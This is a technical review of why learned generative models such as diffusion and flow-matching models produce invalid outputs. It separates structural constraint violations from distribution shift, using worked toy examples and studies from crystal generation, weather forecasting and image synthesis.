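# Constraint violations and distribution shift as sources of failure in learned generative models

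## What a learned generative model is, and what constraints and shift mean

A generative model is a probability distribution from which a computer can draw new samples, such as images, sentences or molecules. A learned generative model gets that distribution from examples. Training adjusts the parameters of a neural network until its samples resemble the examples, so nobody has to write down the rules for, say, a plausible photograph of a dog. These models write text and computer code, reconstruct medical images from incomplete measurements, and predict how a drug molecule sits in a protein's pocket.

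Two kinds of failure recur across these uses. The output may break a rule that every valid output must obey, as when a predicted molecule has two atoms in the same place. Or the input may be unlike anything in the training data, so that little of what the model learned applies to it. The two often occur together, and we can't always tell from a bad output which one caused it. The cause matters because the remedies differ, and enforcing a rule does not make up for missing data.

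### How the main families of model generate

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard set-up. The training examples come from an unknown distribution p_data, and a network with parameters φ represents a distribution p_φ. Training adjusts φ to make some measure of the gap between the two distributions small. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over real data of log p_data(x) − log p_φ(x). The first term does not depend on φ, so minimising the divergence amounts to maximising the average log probability that the model gives to the training examples. This method, called maximum likelihood, requires samples from p_data but not a formula for it.

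Most models in use generate an output x from an input (or condition) c, such as a prompt, a protein sequence, or a set of measurements. Such a model is a conditional generator p(x | c), which defines a separate distribution over outputs for each c. Two draws for the same c can differ, either because several answers are correct (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the training data don't determine the answer (epistemic uncertainty).

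Developers train a single network that takes the input c as an extra argument and covers all its values, as *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) describes. The network therefore returns an output for any c in the right format, including values that never occurred in training. The guide adds that conditioning works best where many training examples share the same c, as they do with class labels. A protein sequence used as c, however, may occur in the training set only once.

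Autoregressive models, the family behind most chatbots, cut the output into a sequence of pieces and multiply conditional probabilities:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) · …

In text, the pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network takes the input and the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A random draw from these probabilities picks one, and the process repeats. The probabilities at each step sum to one by construction, so multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives an exact probability for the whole text.

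Normalizing flows and variational autoencoders also train by likelihood (the autoencoder only approximately), but they produce the whole output from a random vector z, usually Gaussian. A normalizing flow sends z through an invertible map g, and the density of x = g(z) follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂g⁻¹(x)/∂x|

The determinant accounts for how much the map stretches or squeezes volume around x. A variational autoencoder does not require an invertible map. Its decoder turns z into a distribution over x, so computing the exact likelihood would require an intractable integral over all z. A second network, the encoder, therefore estimates which z could have produced a given x, and training maximises a lower bound on the log likelihood. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) point out in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* that practitioners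 often use such models as density estimators, feeding in a finished x and reading off how probable the model makes it.

In a diffusion model, a fixed process adds Gaussian noise to each training example until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse the process. To do this, the network learns the score, ∇ₓ log p(x), which is the gradient of the log density and points towards higher density at every point x. The score of the noisy data is unknown, but *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes how a network can learn it. Adding noise of standard deviation σ to one training example x₀ gives x_σ. The score for this single example is −(x_σ − x₀)/σ², a vector pointing straight back to x₀. A network that fits these vectors as closely as possible across all examples learns the score of the whole noisy distribution.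 Generation starts from pure noise and follows the learned score while the noise level falls towards zero.

Flow matching also turns noise into samples, using a learned velocity field. In the simplest version, training draws a noise point and a data point, picks a position on the straight line between them, and fits the network's output there to the direction of the line. To generate a sample, the model starts from noise and follows the learned velocities. According to *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026), flow matching from Gaussian noise is equivalent to diffusion up to a rescaling of time, given matching choices of noise schedule and prediction target. This report treats the two as one family.

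### Structural constraints

A structural constraint assigns each input c a set C(c) of valid outputs, and an output x satisfies the constraint if it lies in C(c). *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows* (2026) works with sets defined by equations and inequalities, which may be nonlinear. *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching via Randomized Exploration* (2025) separately treats the case where a differentiable distance to the valid set is available and the case where there is only a yes-or-no oracle that tests whether an output is valid.

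The rule that atoms may not overlap is a set of inequalities. For every pair of atoms not bonded to each other, the distance between their centres must be at least some minimum, which depends on the two elements. A JSON schema is closer to a grammar. JSON is a text format for structured data, and a schema lists the fields that a document must have and the type of each. A validator only accepts or rejects the document, so it gives no gradient for fixing an error such as a missing bracket. Conservation of mass is an equation. In a simulation of a closed tank, the mass summed over all grid cells must equal the mass at the start. The starting state is part of the input, so in this case the valid set changes with c.

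None of these rules depends on how often an output occurs. A molecule of a kind that no chemist has seen still satisfies the first rule if its atoms are far enough apart. The training data may also contain violations. *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows* explicitly allows the data distribution to extend outside the valid set, and it uses a velocity field trained without the constraint. Being invalid is therefore a separate property from being unlike the training data, even without unusual inputs.

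*HardFlow* (2025) uses the term "hard constraint" only for conditions like these, which must not be violated, and distinguishes them from soft attributes, which are merely desirable. *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching* (2026) holds that samples in scientific work must satisfy physical laws precisely to have any real meaning. Satisfying the constraints is necessary but not sufficient, because an output can lie in C(c) and still be a bad answer to c, in which case it is valid but wrong. The violation rate, the share of sampled outputs that fall outside C(c), does not count such outputs.

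In a toy example, a model's input is an angle c, and the correct output is the point (cos c, sin c) on the unit circle. The constraint is x₁² + x₂² = 1, whatever the angle. The training set contains angles from 0 to 180 degrees, so it only has points on the upper half of the circle. If the requested angle is 90 degrees, the correct output is (0, 1). The point (0, 1.2) breaks the constraint, which a checker can detect without knowing the requested angle. The point (1, 0) satisfies the constraint but is wrong for this angle. A request for 270 degrees is a shifted input. Its correct output, (0, −1), satisfies the same constraint, but the training set has no examples near it.

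### Support, manifold and direction

The support of a distribution is, informally, the set over which its probability is spread. Single points of a continuous distribution have probability zero, so the exact definition includes a point if every open region around it has positive probability. In the toy model, the support of the training inputs is the interval from 0 to 180 degrees, and the support of the training outputs is the upper half circle. The constraint set is the full circle, so points on the lower half satisfy the constraint but do not appear in the training data.

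The half circle is a one-dimensional curve in a two-dimensional plane. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues defend the hypothesis that much high-dimensional data similarly lies on a smooth surface of far lower dimension, called the data manifold. If every pixel of an image is drawn at random, the result will almost never be a natural image, yet a natural image stays natural under many slight deformations. Estimates of the dimension of common image datasets are orders of magnitude below the number of pixels. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis is an idealisation, since real data may only cluster near a surface, or near one whose dimension varies from place to place. Text needs a different hypothesis altogether, because strings are discrete.

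A density spread over the plane gives the circle probability zero, because probability is an integral over area and a curve has no area. Practically every sample from a model with such a density would therefore violate the equation, though perhaps most would do so only slightly. To measure a useful violation rate for equality constraints, we need a tolerance, such as accepting samples within 0.01 of the circle.

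At each point of a manifold, the tangent directions run along it and the normal directions lead off it. On the circle at angle c, the tangent direction is (−sin c, cos c) and the normal direction is (cos c, sin c). A normal error of size δ changes the radius by δ. A tangent error of the same size changes the radius from 1 to √(1 + δ²), roughly 1 + δ²/2, so a small tangent error produces a point that is slightly wrong but nearly valid. For example, a tangent error of 0.1 moves the point only about 0.005 off the circle.

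Near the manifold, the score points mostly in the normal direction. If we pool the toy model's training points, ignore their angles, and blur them with noise of standard deviation σ, the radial component of the score at radius r, close to the middle of the arc, is about (1 − r)/σ². At r = 1.1, the score therefore points inward with a magnitude of about 40 when σ is 0.05 and about 1,000 when σ is 0.01.

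That pull may explain a result in *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data manifold?* (Chandramoorthy and de Clercq, 2025). They corrupted the score at every step of a diffusion model whose data lay along two crescents in the plane. Even with large errors, the samples mostly moved along the crescents instead of leaving them. Their proof covers only infinitesimal errors, so experiments are needed to determine how far the effect extends to badly trained models.

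### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and the inputs it was trained on. Most of the literature on it concerns classifiers and uses x for the input and y for the label. In this report's notation, the input is c, and its distribution changes from p(c) in training to a different distribution q(c) in use.

The mildest kind of shift is a new mix of familiar inputs. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) represents the training data as a weighted sum of groups and changes only the weights. In the toy model, users might ask mostly for angles between 170 and 180 degrees. None of these requests is new, but the average error rises if the model is worse at those angles.

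Inputs outside the training support, such as 270 degrees, are a harder case. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the training distribution would produce rarely or never, so the term also covers groups whose training weight was close to zero. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. It classifies this as covariate shift, a change in the inputs while the relation between input and correct output stays the same. By that definition, a change in the mix of inputs alone is also a covariate shift, but *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term for test inputs that reach regions disjoint from the training data.

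The relation between input and correct output can also change while the inputs stay the same, which is called concept shift. Suppose users of the toy model begin to measure angles clockwise. A request for 90 degrees now means (0, −1), but the model still returns (0, 1). The request looks familiar and the output lies on the circle, so neither an input check nor a constraint check will catch the error.

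It is unclear what a changed relation would be for a request of 270 degrees. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual definition of concept shift fails for inputs outside the training support, because the training distribution does not determine the correct output there. In the toy model, the rules (cos c, sin c) and (cos c, |sin c|) agree on every training angle, but at 270 degrees the first gives (0, −1) and the second gives (0, 1), both of which are on the circle.

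Chen and Xia propose a replacement that stays well defined. It pairs training inputs with inputs in use so that the total distance between partners is small (optimal transport, with an extra term that makes the pairing unique), then averages the difference between the correct outputs within each pair. The result can be estimated from labelled samples, but it no longer isolates a change of rule. For example, if the rule is (cos c, sin c) everywhere and 270 degrees is paired with any training angle, the two correct outputs are at least √2 apart, so the measure indicates a concept shift even though the rule never changed.

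Some generative models, such as a model that produces faces, take no input when generating. For these models, shift can mean that the model is asked to score an existing x from a different distribution than the training data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use "out-of-distribution" in this sense. Shift can also mean that the samples are supposed to represent a population that the training data did not, such as the faces of another country.

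### Scoring a detector

Much of the evidence on distinguishing the two failures concerns detectors, which score each input or output, with higher scores meant to signal trouble. The usual summary of a detector's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three shifted requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two familiar ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The shifted request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

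A detector's AUROC depends on which cases count as positive. Distance from the circle perfectly detects points off the circle. Its AUROC for detecting shifted requests would be 0.5 if the toy model's outputs were off the circle equally often, and equally far, at 90 and 270 degrees.

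## How the two sources of failure differ and when they can be told apart

A constraint violation is a flaw in an output, and we can check for one without the training data. Distribution shift is a change in the inputs that can cause bad outputs, including ones that violate constraints, so both terms can apply to the same failure. We can look for shift before the model generates anything.

### The four combinations

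An input can be familiar or OOD, and an output can be valid or violating. The table shows the four combinations for the circle model, which was trained on angles from 0 to 180 degrees, and splits the valid outputs into correct and wrong ones.

| Requested angle | Valid and correct | Valid but wrong | Violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° (familiar) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1.2) |
| 270° (OOD) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −0.5) |

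Distribution shift cannot explain the point (0, 1.2) at 90 degrees, because the training set has examples all around that angle. At 270 degrees, a model that had learned the alternative rule (cos c, |sin c|) would return (0, 1). That failure comes from the gap in the training data, and a constraint check would not detect it.

The point (0, −0.5) combines an OOD input with a violation, but the shift need not have caused the violation. The model may miss the circle just as often and as badly at 90 degrees. We can't tell from a single output, so we have to compare failure rates over many familiar and many new inputs. Learned docking models produce all four combinations on real proteins, as the section on protein–ligand structure prediction describes.

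### An accounting identity

Let P be the familiar inputs and Q the new ones. V_P and V_Q are the violation rates on each, and W_P and W_Q are the shares of outputs that are valid but wrong. Every failed output either violates the constraint or is valid but wrong, and none is both. The failure rate on Q is therefore V_Q + W_Q, and adding and subtracting the rates on P gives

V_Q + W_Q = V_P + W_P + (V_Q − V_P) + (W_Q − W_P).

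Suppose, with invented numbers, that V_P = 0.08, W_P = 0.05, V_Q = 0.20 and W_Q = 0.30. Then

0.50 = 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.25.

The model's failure rate rises from 13% on familiar inputs to 50% on the new inputs (Q). Of that 37-point increase, 12 points are constraint violations and 25 are outputs that are valid but wrong. A developer who monitors only the violation rate would see it rise from 8% to 20% and miss about two thirds of the increase in failures.

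Enforcing the constraint could lower the failure rate on Q from 0.50 to 0.30 at best, if every violating output became correct. If every violating output became valid but wrong, the rate would stay at 0.50.

The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any two sets of inputs. Interpreting the two differences as effects of distribution shift requires four more assumptions, any of which could be false.

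### When the differences measure the effect of shift

Telling the two failures apart requires a reliable way to check the constraint, which even a rule that sounds exact may lack. In crystals, charge neutrality requires the charges of all atoms to sum to zero, and a checker tests a chemical formula by trying the possible charges of each element. *Crystal Diffusion Variational Autoencoder for Periodic Material Generation* (2021) reports that one such checker accepted about 50% of the real materials in MP-20, a standard training set for crystal generators. A revised checker, which automatically accepts any all-metal composition, accepted about 90%. If a model had generated these materials, changing the checker would have cut its measured violation rate from about 50% to about 10%.

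Checker errors distort the comparison between P and Q less if they are equally common on both. If a checker misses a share m of the violations and wrongly flags a share f of the valid outputs, the measured violation rate is V(1 − m) + (1 − V)f. The measured difference between Q and P is then (1 − m − f)(V_Q − V_P), so the errors shrink a real difference but cannot create one.

The constraint must also be valid on both P and Q. The original crystal checker was unsuitable for alloys, so the 2021 paper replaced it. If familiar requests were mostly for oxides and new ones mostly for alloys, the original checker would show a jump in violations on Q even if the model did equally well on both. More training data on alloys would not fix this, because the error would be in the rule.

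We also have to measure familiarity without using the model's errors or the true outcomes, since otherwise the argument becomes circular. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used days that broke local records for heat, cold or wind as out-of-distribution tests of learned weather models. But a record is an outcome, while a weather model's input is the state of the atmosphere some days earlier. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond the record* that a new local record may resemble conditions from elsewhere in a globally trained model's training data, and that an unfamiliar atmospheric state need not break any record.

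Selecting cases by outcome can also make an ideal forecast look bad. Suppose the ideal forecast for a set of days is 30 °C, and actual temperatures are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Days that end up above 34 °C average about 34.7 °C, so the forecast appears to be 4.7 degrees too low. For days above 36 °C, it appears to be 6.6 degrees too low. Zhang and colleagues found that underprediction grew as records were broken by larger margins, and they took this as strong evidence that the models extrapolate poorly, but the same pattern would appear even if the models extrapolated well.

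Lastly, the new inputs must not simply be harder. A blurred photograph is hard for any model, even one trained on many blurred photographs. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) sets out the usual way to split a performance drop into two terms. One term changes the mix of inputs while holding the average loss at each input fixed, and the other changes that loss. But the old average loss is undefined at an input that never occurred in training.

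Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this problem by making the comparison only where the two sets of inputs overlap. They define a shared distribution proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are the densities of the training inputs and the new inputs. Its density is high where both kinds of input are common. They then move from the training inputs to the shared inputs, switch from the old relation between input and outcome to the new one, and move from the shared inputs to the new inputs. The changes in loss at these steps measure, in order, the effect of more inputs that are hard but familiar, the effect of the changed relation, and the effect of inputs that were rare or absent in training.

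In one of the paper's examples, a model that predicts employment was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. If Maryland just has more people from groups that were already hard to predict, reweighting the West Virginia data may help. If it has people from groups that West Virginia lacks, developers need new data. The last term still doesn't separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, because it is also large when the rare inputs would be hard even for a model with plenty of data on them.

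### Using a reference method to control for difficulty

A method that did not learn from the training data can serve as a control, because gaps in those data cannot affect it. If it also does worse on Q, the new inputs are probably harder.

Suppose a reference method's failure rate rises from 0.20 on P to 0.30 on Q, while the learned model's rises from 0.13 to 0.50 as before. Subtracting the reference's rise of 0.10 from the model's rise of 0.37 leaves 0.27 that difficulty does not explain. This assumes that harder inputs raise both failure rates by the same number of percentage points. If they instead multiply both rates by 1.5, difficulty would raise the model's rate from 0.13 to 0.195, leaving 0.305 unexplained. The two assumptions give similar results here, but they might not if the reference had a very different failure rate on P.

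In weather forecasting, a natural reference for learned models is HRES, the main physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF. It solves equations of atmospheric motion, which stay the same when weather breaks a historical record. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the learned models had smaller errors than HRES across all data for 2020, but HRES was better on record-breaking events at nearly all lead times. It was also better when they selected cases in which the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the record. On its face, this suggests that the learned models get worse on record-breaking events by more than the difficulty of those events can explain.

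Two papers from October 2026 weaken that reading. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who include the lead author of the original study, show in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that the ranking depends on the score. HRES tended to win when they scored only the extremes that occurred, while the learned models generally won under scores that also count false alarms. Models trained to minimise squared error predict an average over possible futures, which flattens extremes, whereas HRES predicts one possible future. HRES therefore differs from the learned models in what it predicts as well as in having no training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the data.

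Van Velthoven and colleagues removed much of that difference. They compared four learned systems that sample many possible futures, including a diffusion model and a flow-matching model, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on data from 2022. For heat two days ahead, the learned systems scored 18 to 34% better than the ensemble at the old record and 55 to 62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. Wind results were mixed.

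This comparison has weaknesses too. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the physics-based ensemble predicted heat events about eight times as often as they happened, so part of the growing lead comes from a fault in that reference. Only 28 such events occurred, counted by grid cell and time, and some rankings reversed when the forecasts were scored against a different dataset. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) also finds that learned ensembles do better on record heat, but states that this does not rule out limits in extrapolation. The evidence that distribution shift makes learned temperature forecasts fail is therefore much weaker than it looked in April 2026. A cleaner test would choose cases by how unfamiliar the input is and give both methods the same target.

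### Hard cases

When a constraint depends on the input, the boundary between a violation and a valid but wrong output depends on how strict the constraint is. Suppose we add to the circle constraint a requirement that the point lie in the lower half for angles between 180 and 360 degrees. The output (0, 1) for 270 degrees, which was valid but wrong, is now a violation. If the constraint required the exact correct point, every wrong output would be a violation and W would be zero. The total V + W is the same under each version of the constraint, but the split between V and W is meaningful only if we fix the constraint before comparing P with Q.

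It may also be possible to check the constraint on new inputs when correctness cannot be checked. Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift*, study requests for combinations of attributes that never occurred together in training. In one experiment, a model trained on face images covering 5 of the 16 combinations of four attributes, such as eyeglasses and blond hair, generated images for all 16. They score realism separately from agreement with the request, because an image can look real and still show the wrong attributes. They also prove that data on the observed combinations do not determine the distribution for an unseen one without assumptions about how the two are related. So a score computed from the training data alone cannot certify that an output is fully correct, but it can be used to judge attributes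 one at a time, provided each attribute varies in the data while the others stay fixed. Estimating W_Q in full requires correct answers from outside the training set, or assumptions that replace them.

Real data sometimes break the rules too. In *Chemical filters for ultra-high-throughput materials screening and generation*, Mastej, Detrattanawichai and colleagues (2026) checked MP-20 for charge neutrality and for a rule about which elements carry positive charge, and 5.4% of the dataset failed. A generator that reproduced MP-20 perfectly would therefore have a violation rate of 5.4%. The six crystal generators they tested had rates between 4.4% and 9.2%, so most of the apparent violations match a rate already present in the data. In *LeMat-GenBench*, Betala, Gleason and colleagues (2025) found that only 96.9% of experimentally observed crystals passed their validity checks. They trace some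 failures of charge neutrality to effects such as partial oxidation, which the checks handle badly. A rule that an existing crystal breaks is not a structural constraint as defined here, but if the database entry is a mistake, the rule stands and the entry should be removed.

Soft constraints have no violation rate until someone picks a threshold. An oxidation state is the charge an atom formally carries in a compound, and most elements have both common and rare ones. Mastej and colleagues let users choose how common a state must be. At the strictest setting, each state must make up at least half of the element's recorded occurrences, and only 59.7% of the MP-20 dataset passes. The pass rates for the six generators are between 41.8% and 54.9%.

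About half of the generated crystals fail the strict filter, but failing it does not show that a crystal is invalid. The filter allows each element only one oxidation state, so it can accept at most one of the known manganese oxides MnO, MnO₂ and Mn₂O₇. Mastej and colleagues therefore interpret the result as a measure of how common the chemistry is. A threshold on frequency does not meet the definition of a structural constraint, because it turns a statistical regularity into a rule. The regularity is still informative, since 65% of the generated compositions that failed the strict filter were above a common cut-off for instability, compared with 38% of those that passed.

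An output can also be new without being a failure of either kind. Betala and colleagues evaluated 2,500 crystals that MatterGen, a diffusion model, had generated without input, so input shift could not arise. Of these, 95.7% were valid, and 70.5% were both valid and absent from a reference database of about 5 million structures. A detector that flagged unusual outputs would flag many of these new, valid crystals. Many may still be poor candidates, since by the benchmark's energy estimates only 0.5% of MatterGen's outputs were stable and another 36% were nearly stable.

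### Learned checkers under shift

Some constraints have no exact checker. For example, nobody has a formula for deciding whether every shadow in a photograph falls the right way, so developers may train a second model to judge. This checker takes the generator's outputs as its inputs, and they can be out of distribution for the checker even if every request to the generator resembled the generator's training data.

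Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, measured how much this matters. They rendered 500 families of scenes, each with one correct image and ten that break physical rules, for example with a missing shadow or a floating object. They fine-tuned the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B on 300 families and tested it on three sets of 50. The first set differed from the training data only in having new scenes. The appearance-shift set also had new combinations of shapes, materials and lighting. The intervention-shift set looked like the training images but used a different method to create each violation. For example, a wrong shadow can come from changing the lighting or from pasting in a shadow rendered under another light.

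The scores below are macro-F1 in percent. F1 combines precision and recall for one category, and macro-F1 averages it over the categories.

| Test images | Is there a violation? | Which violation is it? |
|---|---|---|
| New scenes only | 94.8 | 64.0 |
| Appearance shift | 86.7 | 52.4 |
| Intervention shift | 77.9 | 40.8 |

Performance dropped most when the violations arose in a different way, while the physical rules and the general look of the scenes stayed the same. Esfahani and colleagues conclude that the model relied partly on traces of how the violations were made. Pasting in a shadow, for instance, can leave a faint edge. A checker trained on one generator's mistakes could fail in the same way when a new generator makes different ones.

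Such a checker can make shift appear to raise the violation rate when it doesn't. Suppose a generator's true violation rate is 0.10 on both P and Q, and the checker catches every violation but wrongly flags 5% of valid outputs on P and 15% on Q. The measured rates are 0.145 and 0.235, a rise of 0.09 with no change in the generator. Real checkers can have similar false-alarm rates. The fine-tuned LLaVA model flagged about 14% of correct images even on new scenes with no other shift.

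The benchmark lacks a difficulty control for the shifted images. Human raters scored 82.0 at naming the violation, but they saw only images without appearance or intervention shift. Esfahani and colleagues matched the size of the affected region and the strength of the effect across construction methods, which makes it less likely that the intervention-shift images were simply harder. They report the shifted scores for only one model, LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023, so a stronger checker might lose less.

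## Why models break constraints on familiar inputs

Models that take no input often break rules, and a shift in inputs cannot be the cause. In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on 190,000 images of chessboards, and 71% of the boards it generated showed illegal positions. Their checker accepts the real boards in the dataset, so a faulty rule does not explain the high rate of violations.

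This high rate is surprising because the theory of diffusion models suggests that a model with an imperfect score should still produce mostly valid samples, and err only by producing some kinds too often.

### Why errors off the manifold should be small

Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, derive the main result behind this expectation. They assume that the data lie on a smooth surface without edges, with positive density everywhere on it, and blur them with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Close to the surface, and for small σ, the log density of the blurred data is approximately

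log p_σ(x) = −dist(x)²/(2σ²) + log p_data(x̄) + terms for curvature and dimension,

where dist(x) is the distance from x to the surface and x̄ is the nearest point on it. The first term gives the score its pull of strength dist(x)/σ² straight back to the surface, as on the circle. The information about how often each output occurs only enters through terms of order 1, which don't grow as σ shrinks. Li and colleagues call this a rate separation.

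Suppose σ = 0.1 and the data cover the whole unit circle evenly. (The theorem excludes the toy model's half circle because it has end points.) If the score has an error of 1 pointing outward, the error cancels the pull at a distance of σ² = 0.01, so the balance point moves outward by only 0.01. At σ = 0.01, it would move by 0.0001.

Nothing similar limits an error along the circle. Adding an error of size 1 that points straight down everywhere multiplies the density by exp(−x₂). This makes the bottom of the circle e² ≈ 7.4 times as dense as the top, however small σ is.

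The general theorem is similar. As σ shrinks, samples concentrate on the manifold if the largest score error is small compared with 1/σ². For the samples to reproduce the data's frequencies as well, the error must go to zero. If it stays at order 1, the samples can follow any smooth distribution on the manifold.

Pidstrigach (2022) had already run much the same experiment in *Score-Based Generative Models Detect Manifolds*, adding the downward error to the circle's exact score at every noise level and starting the sampler from noise centred in the wrong place. The samples still lay on the circle but crowded into its lower right part. Pidstrigach also proved that the samples have the same support as the data whenever the score error stays bounded as the noise falls.

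When Pidstrigach replaced the circle with nine points on it, the samples landed only on those nine points. If we treat a training set as the data in the same way, the theorem implies that a model whose error is bounded relative to the score of the training examples can only reproduce those examples. A model that generates anything new must therefore have an unbounded error relative to that score. Its error relative to the score of the true distribution might still be bounded, which would guarantee valid samples, but the training loss only measures error relative to the score of the training examples.

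### Robustness of the support

Chandramoorthy and de Clercq, who ran the experiment on two crescents, explain the effect by treating the sampler as a sequence of small steps. An exact model moves a sample from x to x + δt·v_t(x), where δt is the step length and v_t is the drift, computed from the score or learned as a velocity. An inexact model adds an error ε·χ_t(x), which can point in any direction. They differentiate the density of the finished samples with respect to ε at ε = 0. The derivative at each point equals the exact model's density there times a factor that sums the errors from all steps, so it is zero wherever that density is zero. To first order, then, errors only redistribute probability among outputs that were already possible.

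However, a first-order result guarantees little about errors of finite size. Suppose the valid outputs are the numbers between 0 and 1, with density 6x(1 − x), and an error shifts every sample right by ε. The share of samples beyond 1 is then 3ε² − 2ε³. Its derivative at ε = 0 is zero, so the share is zero to first order, but a shift of 0.1 makes 2.8% of the samples invalid.

Chandramoorthy and de Clercq's second argument follows individual samples. A nudge to a sample partway through generation grows or shrinks by the end, depending on its direction. The directions in which nudges grow most, or shrink least, are the leading Lyapunov vectors. On a manifold of dimension d, alignment means that the d leading vectors at the end of generation are orthogonal to the score, and so run along the manifold. Errors then mostly move samples along the manifold. Chandramoorthy and de Clercq prove that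 alignment holds if, late in generation, the drift attracts samples towards the manifold and the motions along it and off it barely affect each other. These conditions are sufficient, but the paper leaves open how common alignment is in practice.

In a diffusion model of handwritten digits, changing a finished image along the first Lyapunov vector gave another recognisable digit, while changing it along the 100th produced artefacts. In a pretrained model of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, adding an error of 0.1 to the score at every step made no visible difference to the images, and their likelihood stayed about the same even for errors of up to 1. But neither test measures a violation rate, since an image of a horse with five legs could pass both.

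Flow-matching models trained on the two crescents seemed less robust than the diffusion model. Errors of 0.5 and 1 in the velocity pushed samples off the crescents more than similar errors in the score did. The comparison is not fair, though, because the diffusion model used scores computed directly from the known distribution, while the flow-matching models used trained networks, which already had their own errors.

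*Score-based generative models are provably robust* (Mimikos-Stamatopoulos, Zhang and Katsoulakis, 2024) covers errors of finite size. Its main bounds are on the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn the generated distribution into the true one. A Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.01 still allows 1% of samples to lie one unit away from every valid output. For a model of hands, those samples could be images with an extra finger.

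### Mode interpolation

Many datasets fall into separate clusters, or modes, with invalid outputs between them. The simplest case has two clean values, −1 and 1, which are equally likely. After blurring with noise σ, the score is

(−x + tanh(x/σ²))/σ².

At the midpoint, x = 0, the score is zero, but its slope is (1/σ² − 1)/σ², which is 9,900 when σ = 0.1. A sample slightly to either side of the midpoint therefore gets a strong push away from it.

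The term tanh(x/σ²) is the average clean value that could lie behind a noisy value x. At σ = 0.1, it rises from −0.96 to 0.96 as x moves from −0.02 to 0.02. Neural networks tend to learn a gentler slope. Suppose that, at every noise level, a network estimates the clean value as 3x near the midpoint and as −1 or 1 once x is more than a third away from it. A deterministic sampler moves each sample towards the estimated clean value as the noise falls. With this network, a small distance from the midpoint grows by a factor of 100 as σ falls from 0.5 to 0.05. With the exact score, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁸⁵, leaving almost no samples between the modes. About 7 samples in 10,000 start within 1/300 of the midpoint, and the network's smoother score leaves them within 1/3 of it, between the modes.

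Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this failure in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* and named it mode interpolation. They trained an unconditional diffusion model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three Gaussians, centred at 1, 2 and 3 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Some of the 100 million samples they generated fell in the gaps between the modes, where the training set had none. These samples became rarer with more training data and with more sampling steps. Moving the third mode from 3 to 4 also made them rarer in the wider gap. No samples fell between the modes when they ran the sampler with the exact score instead of the network's estimate, which is the best evidence that the learned score caused the failure.

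When Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 25 Gaussians arranged in a square grid, interpolated samples appeared only between nearest neighbours. They then tried images with three columns, one for a triangle, one for a square and one for a pentagon, where each shape was present with probability 0.5. No training image had two of the same shape, but about 5% of the generated images did. Averaging the pixels of two training images would produce a faint overlay, so the interpolation does not happen between pixels. In a projection of the network's internal activations, images with two squares lay between those with the square in one place and those with it in another.

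The last experiment used 5,000 photographs of hands. Aithal and colleagues labelled 128 of the generated images, of which 88 had five fingers and 40 had missing or extra ones. They labelled these images to test a detector based on how much a sample fluctuates during generation, so 40 out of 128 is only a rough estimate of the violation rate. The evidence that mode interpolation is the cause is also weaker here, because the decisive comparison requires the exact score, which nobody knows for photographs of hands.

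### Which assumptions fail between modes

Li and colleagues' expansion holds close to the manifold, where each point has a single nearest point on it. This region excludes the midpoint between two modes, which has two nearest points. Their theorem on score errors covers a larger region, but it requires the largest error there to be small compared with 1/σ². In the example with σ = 0.1, the exact score at x = 0.02 is about 94 and the smoothed network's score is 4, so the error is about 90, while 1/σ² is 100. As σ shrinks, the error at that point grows in proportion to 1/σ² and so never becomes small by comparison. The error is also unbounded, which violates a condition of Pidstrigach's theorem.

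Robustness of the support fails for a related reason. Near the midpoint, small displacements grow fastest in the direction from one mode to the other, which leads off the support. The errors are also much larger than infinitesimal.

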